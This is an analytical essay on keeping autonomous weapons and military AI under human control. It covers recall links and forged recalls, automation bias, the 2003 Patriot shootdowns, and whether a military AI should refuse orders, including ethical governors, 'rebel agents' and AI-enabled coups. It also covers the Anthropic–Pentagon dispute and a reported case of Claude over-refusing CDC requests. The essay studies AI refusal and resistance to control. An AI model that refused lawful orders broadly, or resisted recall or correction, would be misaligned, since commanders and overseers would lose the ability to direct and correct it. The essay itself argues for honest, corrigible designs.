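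The launcher is a harder case. Suppose the aircraft lose contact in 100 missions, and the supervisor would have recalled them in ten. If aircraft that continue succeed 90 per cent of the time, they destroy the launcher in 81 missions where headquarters still wanted it destroyed and in nine where it didn't. Aircraft that return destroy nothing, so continuing is better only if an unwanted strike does less than nine times as much harm as a wanted one does good. That is easily true if an unwanted strike merely wastes a missile, but it may well be false if the strike kills a crew trying to surrender or breaks a ceasefire.

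If the aircraft always return when they lose contact, any enemy with a jammer could send them home. A compromise is to let them continue under tighter rules. They might first climb to regain the signal and, if that fails, fire only at a launcher that has its missile raised and no building within 500 metres. Designers also have to decide how long a silence must last before it counts as lost contact, since hills can interrupt a link for a few seconds. If the aircraft wait two minutes before changing their behaviour, they keep attacking under the normal rules for that time, and no recall can reach them.

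### Forged recalls

An enemy who can fake a recall can protect the launcher without shooting at anything. Making a recall easier to trigger helps both the supervisor and the enemy.

The usual protection is a code that the sender computes from the message and a secret key, and that the aircraft checks before obeying. A 16-bit code has 65,536 possible values, so an enemy trying ten a second would hit the right one in less than two hours. Trying every 64-bit code at that rate would take about 58 billion years. The enemy might instead record a genuine recall and replay it the next day, so each message also needs a timestamp or serial number. Each aircraft needs its own key, since someone could extract the key from one that crashed.

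These checks can also block a genuine recall. Someone has to get the right keys to the right units, often over poor links, and a supervisor with an outdated key can't stop the system. A force can reduce this risk by requiring less proof for a recall than for an attack order. A forged recall would end a mission, which may be serious if the launcher then fires on the convoy, but a forged attack order could turn the force's weapons on its own troops.

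If the aircraft return home whenever they lose contact, authentication codes don't stop an enemy from turning them back, because the enemy can jam the link instead of forging a recall.

### Fifty seconds, or fifteen

If a ship's radar detects a missile 15 kilometres away, the missile reaches the ship in 50 seconds at 300 metres a second, or in 15 seconds at 1,000 metres a second. The crew has only part of that time to decide. Suppose the defence system needs four seconds to establish a track, the crew wants to hit the missile at least 3 kilometres away, and the interceptor takes three seconds to fly that far.

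| | Missile at 300 metres a second | Missile at 1,000 metres a second |
|---|---|---|
| Detection to impact | 50 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Detection until the missile is 3 kilometres away | 40 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Left for a human decision | 33 seconds | 5 seconds |

When a supervisor has only five seconds, the designers' choice of default matters more than his judgement, because he barely has time to read the screen. If he is still working out what it shows when time runs out, a system that needs his approval (human in the loop) will not fire, while one that fires unless he vetoes it (human on the loop) will.

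In Computer Weekly's *Military AI caught in tension between speed and control*, a report on a panel discussion, the political theorist Elke Schwarz argues that people are more likely to trust a machine's decision when they have less time to overrule it. Keith Dear of the technology company Fujitsu told the same panel that humans should set the terms beforehand and leave one AI to watch another. He called keeping a person in the loop as warfare speeds up "a choice to lose", and compared war to stock trading, which people have largely left to computers because of its speed.

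Dear's argument is good where the decision takes five seconds, but weaker for the launcher mission, in which the aircraft could find the launcher at 17:40, send a picture and wait a minute for an objection. If the launcher has a 5 per cent chance of slipping away in any given minute, waiting lowers the chance of success by about a twentieth, and a commander can decide whether the wait is worth the added risk. A ship under attack can't wait in this way. The comparison with trading also supports Dear less than it seems to, since stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast.

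### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Official inquiries into the Patriots' performance describe poor communication, too little time and poor judgement, which are hard to separate.

One of the aircraft was a British Tornado, returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Such missiles home in on radars. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. They received no answer, so they fired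 in self-defence, as their rules allowed. Their missile killed the pilot and the navigator.

The crew had about a minute to decide, which is long for missile defence. The board of inquiry thought waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats, with little attention to false alarms. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were also very broad, because they covered many models from around the world, and a Tornado starting its descent met them.

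The crew also had too little information to doubt the symbol. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wide picture of the airspace. It also lacked the codes for an IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, and the board believed the poor connection might have contributed to this. The Tornado's own IFF had a fault its crew did not know about, most likely a power failure. Humans could have stopped this attack in time, but they lacked the information, and their training had taught them not to wait.

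The other victim was a US Navy pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names as Lieutenant Nathan White. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, reported that the system had classified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy battery. Fox News, reporting on the panel's findings, says a Patriot system had mistakenly tracked his fighter.

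The panel still judged the Patriots a substantial success. They engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and probably stopped every one. But coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights in the same period, with about 60 Patriot batteries deployed. With so many chances to mistake a friend for an enemy, even a very rare failure was likely to happen somewhere. The panel concluded that the Patriots' largely automatic operation, designed for heavy missile attacks, was poorly suited to this war.

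The panel recommended giving operators more oversight and control. This would have suited Iraq, where there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft. But the panel also expected future wars to bring simultaneous missile and air attacks. In those attacks, an operator would have more to check and less time for each decision.

### Do people follow wrong advice?

*Automation bias* is relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, and *algorithm aversion* is rejecting its advice when it deserves trust. Either can be fatal. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

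In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants practised telling their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by features such as the shape of the tail. They then had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, a supposed teammate, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The experimenters described some teammates as extensively tested and others as still in testing, and made their advice right or wrong at random.

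Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. How often they did so after advice from an AI depended on their knowledge of AI and familiarity with it. The estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background, rose to a peak of 25 per cent and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. The rate also depended on skill, at 18 per cent for people who had got every practice round right and more than 25 per cent for those who had got none right.

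These figures are better evidence of who listens to an AI than of who listens too much, because they include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, hardly better than a coin toss. Someone that unsure has good reason to follow a system described as extensively tested.

In 2025, Kahn and her co-authors addressed part of this problem by giving the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey on the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer. In rounds with AI advice, the cadets followed it to switch to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. A statistical model of only the rounds in which the AI was wrong estimated the rates at 8.3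 and 18.2 per cent. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

This is encouraging, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain it, though they say they can't prove that. The public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, who were also volunteers. Both groups reportedly rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, but this rate of algorithm aversion is harder to interpret. The number of rounds analysed is roughly what the design would produce if the analysis included every easier round with AI advice. If it did, many of the people who "rejected" the advice had already given the right answer.

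Kahn and colleagues' experimental design also couldn't measure what they call an error of omission, a failure to act because the machine gave no alert. This is the mistake a supervisor on the loop is most likely to make. Participants had to answer in every round, and the advice prompted them to think again. A supervisor of autonomous aircraft, however, may watch for hours with nothing to do and then have to notice, unprompted, that one attack is wrong.

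### When most vetoes are mistakes

An alert supervisor of an excellent system will usually be wrong to intervene. Suppose the system attacks the wrong thing once in 500 engagements, and the supervisor catches 80 per cent of these errors but also vetoes 5 per cent of correct engagements. In 10,000 engagements the system makes 20 errors. The supervisor stops 16 of them, but also stops 499 of the 9,980 correct engagements, so about 97 per cent of the 515 vetoes are mistakes.

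| System's error rate | Errors stopped in 10,000 engagements | Correct engagements vetoed | Share of vetoes that are mistaken | Correct engagements lost per error stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 800 | 450 | 36% | 0.6 |
| 1 in 50 | 160 | 490 | 75% | 3 |
| 1 in 500 | 16 | 499 | 97% | 31 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 1.6 | 500 | 99.7% | 312 |

The supervisor is equally skilled in every row. His vetoes get worse only because there are fewer errors to find.

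The Patriots in Iraq were nearer the top of the table. They fired at nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft, so about 18 per cent of their targets were wrong. At that rate, the same supervisor would have been right in 78 per cent of his vetoes, though eleven targets are too few to estimate the rate reliably.

When 97 per cent of vetoes are mistaken, the force gives up 31 correct engagements for each error the supervisor prevents. That could be worthwhile in the launcher mission, if the error is a strike on a bus and a lost engagement usually means trying again an hour later. It would be a terrible exchange for a ship, where each lost engagement lets a missile through.

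A supervisor who is much less accurate than a machine can still prevent most of its wrongful attacks, so the machine's greater accuracy isn't enough to support Dear's claim that not delegating to it would be unethical. In the third row of the table, the supervisor misjudges 5 per cent of correct engagements, while the system errs in only 0.2 per cent, yet he prevents four-fifths of the wrongful attacks. Whether to keep him depends on how bad those attacks would be compared with losing the correct engagements he stops.

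Supervisors don't stay equally alert, however. One who repeatedly learns that he stopped a good attack will sensibly become more reluctant to intervene. At five engagements a week, he would see a real error only about once every two years, so he would get little practice at recognising one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varies. Fear of blame may also discourage intervention, because people tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, and for a supervisor on the loop, letting the weapon fire is inaction.

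Suppose the reluctant supervisor now vetoes only 0.5 per cent of correct engagements but catches only 40 per cent of errors. If the system errs once in 500 engagements, he lets 12 errors through in 10,000, up from four. That is still far fewer than the 40 an alert supervisor lets through with a system that errs once in 50. So although supervisors of better systems intervene less, on the whole this does little harm as long as the system stays good.

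The supervisor's reluctance to intervene becomes dangerous when conditions change. If the enemy starts using a new decoy and the error rate jumps to 1 in 20, the system makes 500 errors in 10,000 engagements. An alert supervisor would let 100 of them through, but the reluctant one lets through 300. He became reluctant while the system made few errors, and he may not know that the error rate has risen and the system now needs more checking.

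Even an alert supervisor depends on what others tell him. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos, a former US Army Ranger, describes a mountain battle in Afghanistan in 2009. He heard from radio intercepts that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong place. Two Rangers were wounded. Ramos opposes letting machines make such decisions, but he thinks software that flagged contradictions between reports might have changed the outcome.

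### Limits set before launch

If links fail, time runs out and supervisors stop paying attention, perhaps humans should exercise control earlier. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) argues that a weapon can be under meaningful human control even when nobody can contact it, provided its user understands it and has set suitable limits beforehand. The weapon is then an extension of the user's will, much as a grenade is after it is thrown.

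The limits can be physical. A drone with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away, and one carrying a single grenade can't bring down a tall building. Users can also limit the time and place of an attack, and the kinds of target. Wood's example is an anti-tank weapon that detects its targets by radar, sound and ground vibration, and can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Its user could keep it away from farmland and building sites, or send it at night, when farmers are at home. The user could also require matching readings from several sensors before it fires, or load a list of markings that identify things it must never attack.

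Wood contrasts this with software that recommends targets for a human to approve. If the human simply defers to the software, they control very little, even though they make every final choice. Wood says such software leads people to *offload* their will, whereas a well-limited weapon *extends* it. The experiments on automation bias give his view some support, and it is a fair warning against treating a human's approval as proof of human control.

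His argument is less convincing when the situation changes after launch. Suppose the aircraft take off at 16:00 with good limits on area, time and target, then lose contact without receiving word that the convoy turned back at 17:30. If they destroy the launcher, they will have stayed within every limit but carried out an attack that the commander wanted at 16:00 and no longer wants.

Wood concedes that circumstances can change, even in the time between firing a bullet and its hitting the target, and replies that nobody ever fully controls outcomes. But the length of that delay matters a great deal. Suppose that an event that would make the commander cancel an attack occurs at random, on average once every 50 hours.

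| Weapon | Time from release to attack | Chance that a reason to cancel has arisen |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery shell | 1 minute | 1 in 3,000 |
| Aircraft hunting the launcher | 2 hours | 4 in 100 |
| Drone waiting over a road | 24 hours | 38 in 100 |

Wood's bullet is similar to the shell but not to the waiting drone. He accepts that precautions must be more extensive as the distance in time and space grows, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field.

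Wood also imagines a thermostat that he can adjust only early in the morning. He forgets to turn up the heat before a visit from a colleague whose illness makes cold rooms dangerous. Wood says that the thermostat was still under his control and the fault was his own forgetfulness. That seems right. But suppose the colleague rings at noon to say that he is coming after all. Wood can't turn up the heat, even though he has forgotten nothing. His account explains who is responsible for a weapon that its user chose to release, but a commander who gets new information at 17:30 needs a way to act on it.

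Limits can still replace a recall when the aircraft can detect the change itself. If a school bus drives up beside the launcher, the aircraft may be able to see it, and a rule against firing near buses would work without a link. But only headquarters knows that the convoy has turned back, and the aircraft's sensors can't detect it. An advance control directive could specify what to do in that case, but headquarters would still have to tell the aircraft that it had happened.

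A commander can reduce the risk from changes of that kind by shortening the gap. Sending the aircraft at 17:00 would cut the chance of an outdated attack from 4 per cent to about 2, but it would also halve the time left to search. Alternatively, the aircraft could fly back into radio range every half hour to collect new orders. This would restore some of the ability to interrupt them, but the launcher may move while they are away.

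Limits also work best where there is little to hit except the target. Ramos would consider autonomous weapons at high altitude, over open ocean or in structured airspace, but not in close combat on the ground, where fighters hide among civilians. The distinction is sensible, but the type of environment is only a rough guide to the risk. The Tornado was in structured airspace, flying at the published height and speed for its return to base. The danger came from the number of friendly aircraft in the same airspace, so a commander setting limits has to consider what else will be in the area while the weapon is active.

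## Should a military AI ever refuse an order?

A recall protects people only if someone with authority wants to stop the attack. If the commander orders a crime, a machine that always obeys will commit it. Armies have long had to decide what soldiers should do when given such an order, and their answer is a useful starting point.

### The rule for soldiers

Soldiers must obey lawful orders, and an army can punish them if they don't. But a soldier who carries out a criminal order can't simply blame whoever gave it. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, the order excuses the soldier only if he had a legal duty to obey it, he did not know it was unlawful, and it was not "manifestly unlawful" (*Superior orders and the International Criminal Court* quotes the article in full). An order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always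 counts as manifestly unlawful.

Because of the word "manifestly", soldiers don't have to act as lawyers. A gunner often can't know whether an order to shell a farmhouse is lawful, but can know that an order to shoot prisoners is not. ICC judges have given little guidance on the cases in between. According to the Lieber Institute's *Al Hassan Symposium*, they first discussed the defence of superior orders in the Al Hassan case, on page 815 of an 822-page judgment.

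Article 33 relies on the threat of punishment for people. A machine can't stand trial, so the article doesn't settle whether engineers should build one that refuses orders.

### A launcher beside a hospital

Suppose the four aircraft find the launcher at 17:40, parked beside a hospital, and the commander orders them to attack. The launcher is a legitimate target, and attacking it can be lawful even though it is beside a hospital. But the laws of war forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and they require precautions to reduce that harm.

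The order may well be lawful if the convoy is about to come within range and a small missile would destroy the launcher and break some hospital windows. If the convoy is already safe and the only missile left would bring down a ward full of patients, the order is very probably a crime. An order to fire at the hospital itself to punish the town is manifestly unlawful.

Aircraft that can't refuse will carry out all three orders. Letting them refuse may prevent the attack on the hospital, but they may also refuse the lawful strike, and the convoy may be harmed as a result. The commander also loses some control even if the aircraft never make a mistake, because he can no longer assume that an order to attack will lead to an attack.

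### Why build a machine that can refuse?

In the late 2000s, the roboticist Ronald Arkin developed one of the first detailed designs for a military AI that can refuse an order, with funding from the US Army. His *ethical governor* is a separate piece of software between the program that plans an attack and the weapon that carries it out. It first checks that the mission's orders require the attack and that no rule forbids it. It then estimates the damage to civilians and searches for a weapon and position that would keep the damage proportionate. If either check fails or it finds no such option, it withholds fire. A human can override the refusal, but the system gives the reason for its refusal and records who took responsibility for the override.

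Arkin tested the idea in a simulation based on a real event in Afghanistan. A drone finds Taliban fighters lined up at a funeral, and the governor blocks the attack because the fighters are in a cemetery. American officers made the same decision in the real case. Arkin argues that such a machine might behave better than soldiers, who can be frightened, angry or loyal to comrades who have done wrong, but he doesn't claim it would be perfect.

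The cemetery is an easy test because someone can mark it on a map beforehand. Proportionality is much harder to automate. The governor can compare expected deaths with a limit, but a human has to decide how many deaths destroying one launcher would justify, and that number changes when the convoy turns back.

Alexandra Coman and David Aha, who studied the subject at the US Naval Research Laboratory, gave a more general account in *AI Rebel Agents* (2018). Their "rebel agents" can object to, refuse or resist the goals or plans they are assigned. One reason to want such agents is that a machine may have information its commander lacks. In the launcher mission, the aircraft might detect patients on stretchers behind a building that the commander's map shows as a warehouse. A refusal would then save an honest commander from a terrible mistake. This seems the best everyday reason for letting machines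 refuse, since most commanders don't want to commit crimes, but it supports objection and refusal much more strongly than resistance.

Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors (2025) propose that developers should design AI agents to reject illegal actions, even when those actions would serve the people the agents work for, according to the summary in *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025). Human agents already have this duty. An employee who commits fraud for an employer is guilty of fraud, and the law of agency developed on that assumption, partly to stop employers from profiting by having others break the law for them. An AI agent without this duty would be willing to carry out illegal orders that a human employee might refuse.

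The threat of punishment is unlikely to make AI agents obey the law. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) lists several obstacles: designers may not want to build in penalties that cost them money, people may be unable to disable very capable agents, and nobody knows whether the threat would deter a machine whose motives differ from a human's. It therefore considers agents that treat the law as a reason to act, and so comply even when no one could punish them.

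The argument with the highest stakes is about coups. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that seizing power by force has so far required the cooperation of many people. In Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite unit balked at storming the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. A leader with an army of fully obedient machines wouldn't need soldiers to cooperate.

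If a plot needs 20 officers to obey, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all 20 obey is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. If a single program with the same chance of refusing directs all the weapons, the plotters are obeyed 90 per cent of the time. Officers' decisions aren't fully independent, since each watches what the others do, but officers still vary more than copies of one program.

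By the same calculation, letting the program refuse orders is risky. If a flaw makes it reject a lawful order, every weapon that runs it may reject that order at once. An army can usually replace one officer who refuses, but it may be unable to replace all its aircraft.

A ban on attacking the country's own parliament also requires less legal judgment than the hospital case, but the machine still needs the right facts. Plotters could tell it that terrorists had seized the building, and in a real coup both sides may claim to be the lawful government.

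### Why build one that can't?

Machines may be bad at judging what is lawful. Schieman's doubts about teaching them abstract rules matter more when a machine can refuse orders, because a refusal overrules a human who may understand the situation better. The damage from poor judgment depends heavily on how readily the machine refuses.

Suppose, using invented figures, that commanders give 10,000 attack orders, ten of which are crimes. A machine with a broad rule refuses any order it classifies as probably unlawful. It refuses nine of the criminal orders, but also about 200 lawful ones. A machine with a narrow rule refuses only orders it classifies as manifestly unlawful. It refuses six of the criminal orders and about five lawful ones. The narrow rule therefore allows three more crimes but wrongly blocks about 195 fewer lawful orders.

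| Rule | Crimes refused, out of 10 | Lawful orders refused, out of 9,990 | Share of refusals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad: refuse if probably unlawful | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| Narrow: refuse only if manifestly unlawful | 6 | 5 | 55% |

The broad rule stops three more crimes but blocks 195 more lawful attacks. Commanders would also learn to ignore it, because someone who finds that 24 out of 25 refusals are mistakes will override the next one without much thought. The threshold that international law sets for soldiers therefore suits machines fairly well, though using it means accepting that they will carry out some orders that are less obviously criminal.

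Enemies can also exploit a machine's refusals. They already park launchers beside hospitals because human commanders hesitate to fire there, but commanders differ and can reconsider. If an autonomous aircraft always refuses to fire within 200 metres of a hospital, an enemy who captures and tests one can discover the distance and park every launcher 190 metres from a hospital. The laws of war contain no such fixed distance, so a crude refusal rule can give the enemy more protection than the law does. A more capable machine would reduce the problem by judging each case, but its refusals would be harder to predict.

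Others object that the laws of war leave it to humans to judge whether an attack is lawful, and that humans must answer for the decision. Commanders may judge less carefully if a machine checks their orders, assuming it would refuse anything illegal. The narrow rule in the table lets through four in ten criminal orders. If commanders grew careless and gave 30 criminal orders instead of ten, 12 would get through, two more than with no check. Once such orders become more than two and a half times as common, more get through than if the machine had never checked them.

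It is hard to say how likely commanders are to become less alert if a machine also checks their orders. Military lawyers already check orders, and few people think armies should dismiss them to keep commanders alert. But a lawyer can question the commander and explain a doubt, while commanders may take a machine's silence as approval. A force could at least tell its commanders that this silence is not evidence that an order is lawful.

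### Declining without resisting

A military AI that refuses to fire need not also work against its commander, though much of the case against refusal assumes it will. Engineers could build one that is allowed to decline an order to use force and report why, but not to deceive anyone, resist shutdown or carry out a plan of its own.

In the hospital case, the aircraft would report that they were holding fire because they had detected patients beside the launcher. They would stay in position, keep sending pictures, and turn back if recalled. They would not falsely report a missile fault, warn the hospital, or block another aircraft from attacking. Aircraft that refused an order this way could still be corrigible, because they would let authorised people correct, replace or reprogram them.

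Honesty about the refusal matters because a commander who knows that the aircraft have refused can look at the pictures, change the order, override the refusal or send a crewed aircraft. If the aircraft falsely report that a missile has failed, he will send for a mechanic, and he may trust the same software with a more important mission the next day.

The arrangement gives limited protection against a commander determined to commit the crime, because he can override the refusal or have an engineer remove it. But this takes time and may require other people, who can also refuse and whom a court can punish. The arrangement's value against a coup therefore depends largely on how many people have to agree before anyone can change the software. If one general can change it alone with a password, the refusal will barely delay the coup.

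Declining an order can also cause harm. If a ship's defence gun declines to fire at a missile 12 seconds away, the crew may die. If aircraft decline a lawful strike on a launcher, the launcher may fire on a convoy. Infantry who have left cover because they were promised air support are worse off if the aircraft then decline than if nobody had made the promise. In such cases, the machine's objections should be settled during planning, so that if it declines, the commander still has alternatives.

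Designers would let the machine decline orders to use force but not orders to stop, because a recall it could decline would be of little use. A corrupt commander could exploit this rule by recalling aircraft that are protecting a refugee camp so that a militia can attack it. The aircraft would have to leave. They could object and report the order, but staying to defend the camp would mean acting on a plan of their own.

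If the aircraft report their refusal only to the commander who gave the criminal order, nobody else may ever hear of it. A force could have the software automatically copy every refusal to a military lawyer or an inspector outside the chain of command. Humans would choose the recipient beforehand, so the software wouldn't decide for itself whom to alert.

### Commander, state, law and manufacturer

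A commander must follow rules set by the government, the law binds them both, and the company that made the software may have rules of its own. Suppose the government has banned all strikes within 500 metres of hospitals, and the commander orders an AI-controlled aircraft to strike 100 metres from one. The aircraft should decline because the government outranks the commander, even if the strike would otherwise be lawful. If the government itself orders a manifestly unlawful attack, the case for refusal has to rest on the law rather than on rank.

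One could let the machine attack only when nobody on the list objects. Each veto would prevent some wrongful attacks but also block some lawful ones. If each of the four independently blocked 2 per cent of lawful attacks by mistake, about 92 per cent of lawful attacks would go ahead.

The manufacturer's place on this list is the most disputed. The manufacturer doesn't command troops and voters can't remove it, but it may know better than anyone where its product fails. The power it gets from its rules depends on how it enforces them.

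| Where the manufacturer's limit is | What happens when the commander orders a strike that it forbids |
|---|---|
| In the contract | The aircraft attack. The manufacturer can complain, sue or stop supplying the software. |
| In the model's training | The software may decline. The commander needs an override, a retrained model or a different one. |
| In a remote switch | The manufacturer can stop the software during the mission, if it has a link. |

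A manufacturer with a remote switch would almost be part of the chain of command, but would have none of a commander's duties. A contract gives the manufacturer far less power over any particular attack.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

These differences became important in 2026, when the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fell out with Anthropic, the maker of the language model Claude. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts that August in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

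American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

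Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he said that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". Anthropic believed that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might cause. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

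The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic at a meeting on 24 February that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and announced the designation.

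The department's fullest explanation is a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations, and wrote that the company had demanded a role in approving operational decisions. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had stated at a December meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. In the launcher mission, that would mean calling Anthropic at 17:40 while the launcher prepared to move. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions apart from the usage policy.

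She also found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and cannot see what the department asks it. The usage limits were purely contractual. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that the designation under one federal statute was illegal. Both sides accepted that the department remained free to choose another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help it switch.

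Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had supported the department in court, objected the next day. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, he accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argued that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over its lawful military uses.

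The department had also designated Anthropic under a second statute, and only the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit could review that designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court refused in April to suspend the designation and upheld it on 25 September. The vote was 2–1. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion. The majority noted that Anthropic, by its own account, builds restrictions into Claude, and concluded that the department had therefore "reasonably feared" that the company might design Claude to prevent uses the department considered authorised and necessary. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the statute depends "on what Anthropic does,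 not why Anthropic does it".

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, she thought a supplier that openly enforces its own limits does not pose the kind of risk the statute covers.

The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their defence work. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority had turned a statute about hostile foreign actors into one that could cover every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse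 wrote that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings three times since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

On the evidence, the department had little reason to fear that Anthropic would switch Claude off during an operation. Its worry about training is better supported. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Nothing in the record suggests that anyone intended this, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it. The department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it, which should reveal frequent refusals. But testers could easily miss refusals, intended or not, that occurred in only one kind of situation in 10,000.

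Neither court had to decide whether a military AI should refuse unlawful orders, and the two restrictions go beyond refusing such orders. A model that followed only the law could accept "all lawful uses", including autonomous attacks that its maker considered too unreliable to attempt. The Pentagon's wording also doesn't specify who decides whether a use is lawful. If the department always decides, the phrase gives no protection when the department is wrong.

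### Who should own the limits?

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, use the dispute to argue that no supplier should be able to decide what an armed force can do. They define *decision sovereignty* as a state's control over six parts of an AI-supported decision:

- which outputs may inform which actions
- which model handles each task
- when to change or restore a version
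- what the system refuses and when it alerts a human
- what it records
- who gives final approval

A force can lack this control even if a human approves every strike. Suppose software proposes targets for an officer to approve, but its supplier has trained it never to propose anything near a hospital. The officer makes every final choice, but the software never shows him a launcher near one. Wei and Shu add that a supplier can gain influence without ill intent if it updates a model or threatens to withdraw it, or if officers get used to what its product will and won't do.

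Wei and Shu would put a layer of state-owned software around the supplier's model. The model would produce analysis in a standard format, the software would apply the state's rules, and authorised people would decide whether to act. The force could then replace one company's model with another's and keep its own rules and records. Wei and Shu suggest testing whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. The president allowed six months for phasing out Claude, which suggests that parts of the American government would have failed this test if they had lost Claude overnight.

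The proposal is an untested outline, and the method behind it is secret. It fits advisory software much better than autonomous weapons. Wei and Shu say that a model's output must never directly trigger an attack, which rules out the launcher mission as the commander planned it, because the aircraft can fire without further approval.

Although the outer layer can block a strike that the model recommends, it can't make the model recommend a strike that its training leads it to refuse. The force needs another model for that, and it would have to repeat much of its testing before it could predict the replacement's behavior.

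A coup plotter would also want control over what the AI refuses. Wei and Shu would give that control to "a state or authorized military institution", which in practice might mean one general and his staff. If the rule against manifestly unlawful attacks is in the state's own layer, it protects the public from that general only if changing it requires the consent of people he doesn't command.

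## Do today's AI models show these conflicts?

An invented mission can show why software might break its limits, whoever owns them, but finding out whether it does requires testing real software. Most public tests use general-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, or *agents*, which are language models that can use tools and work through long tasks. These are civilian products, but armed forces use them too, as the dispute over Claude showed. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that developers are also working on applications to help senior officials compare courses of action.

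### Language models in invented crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), language models ran eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. In each simulation, one model played all eight countries and chose each day from 27 actions, which ranged from peace talks to a full nuclear attack. Each of five models played ten simulations from each of three starting points: peace, an invasion and a cyberattack.

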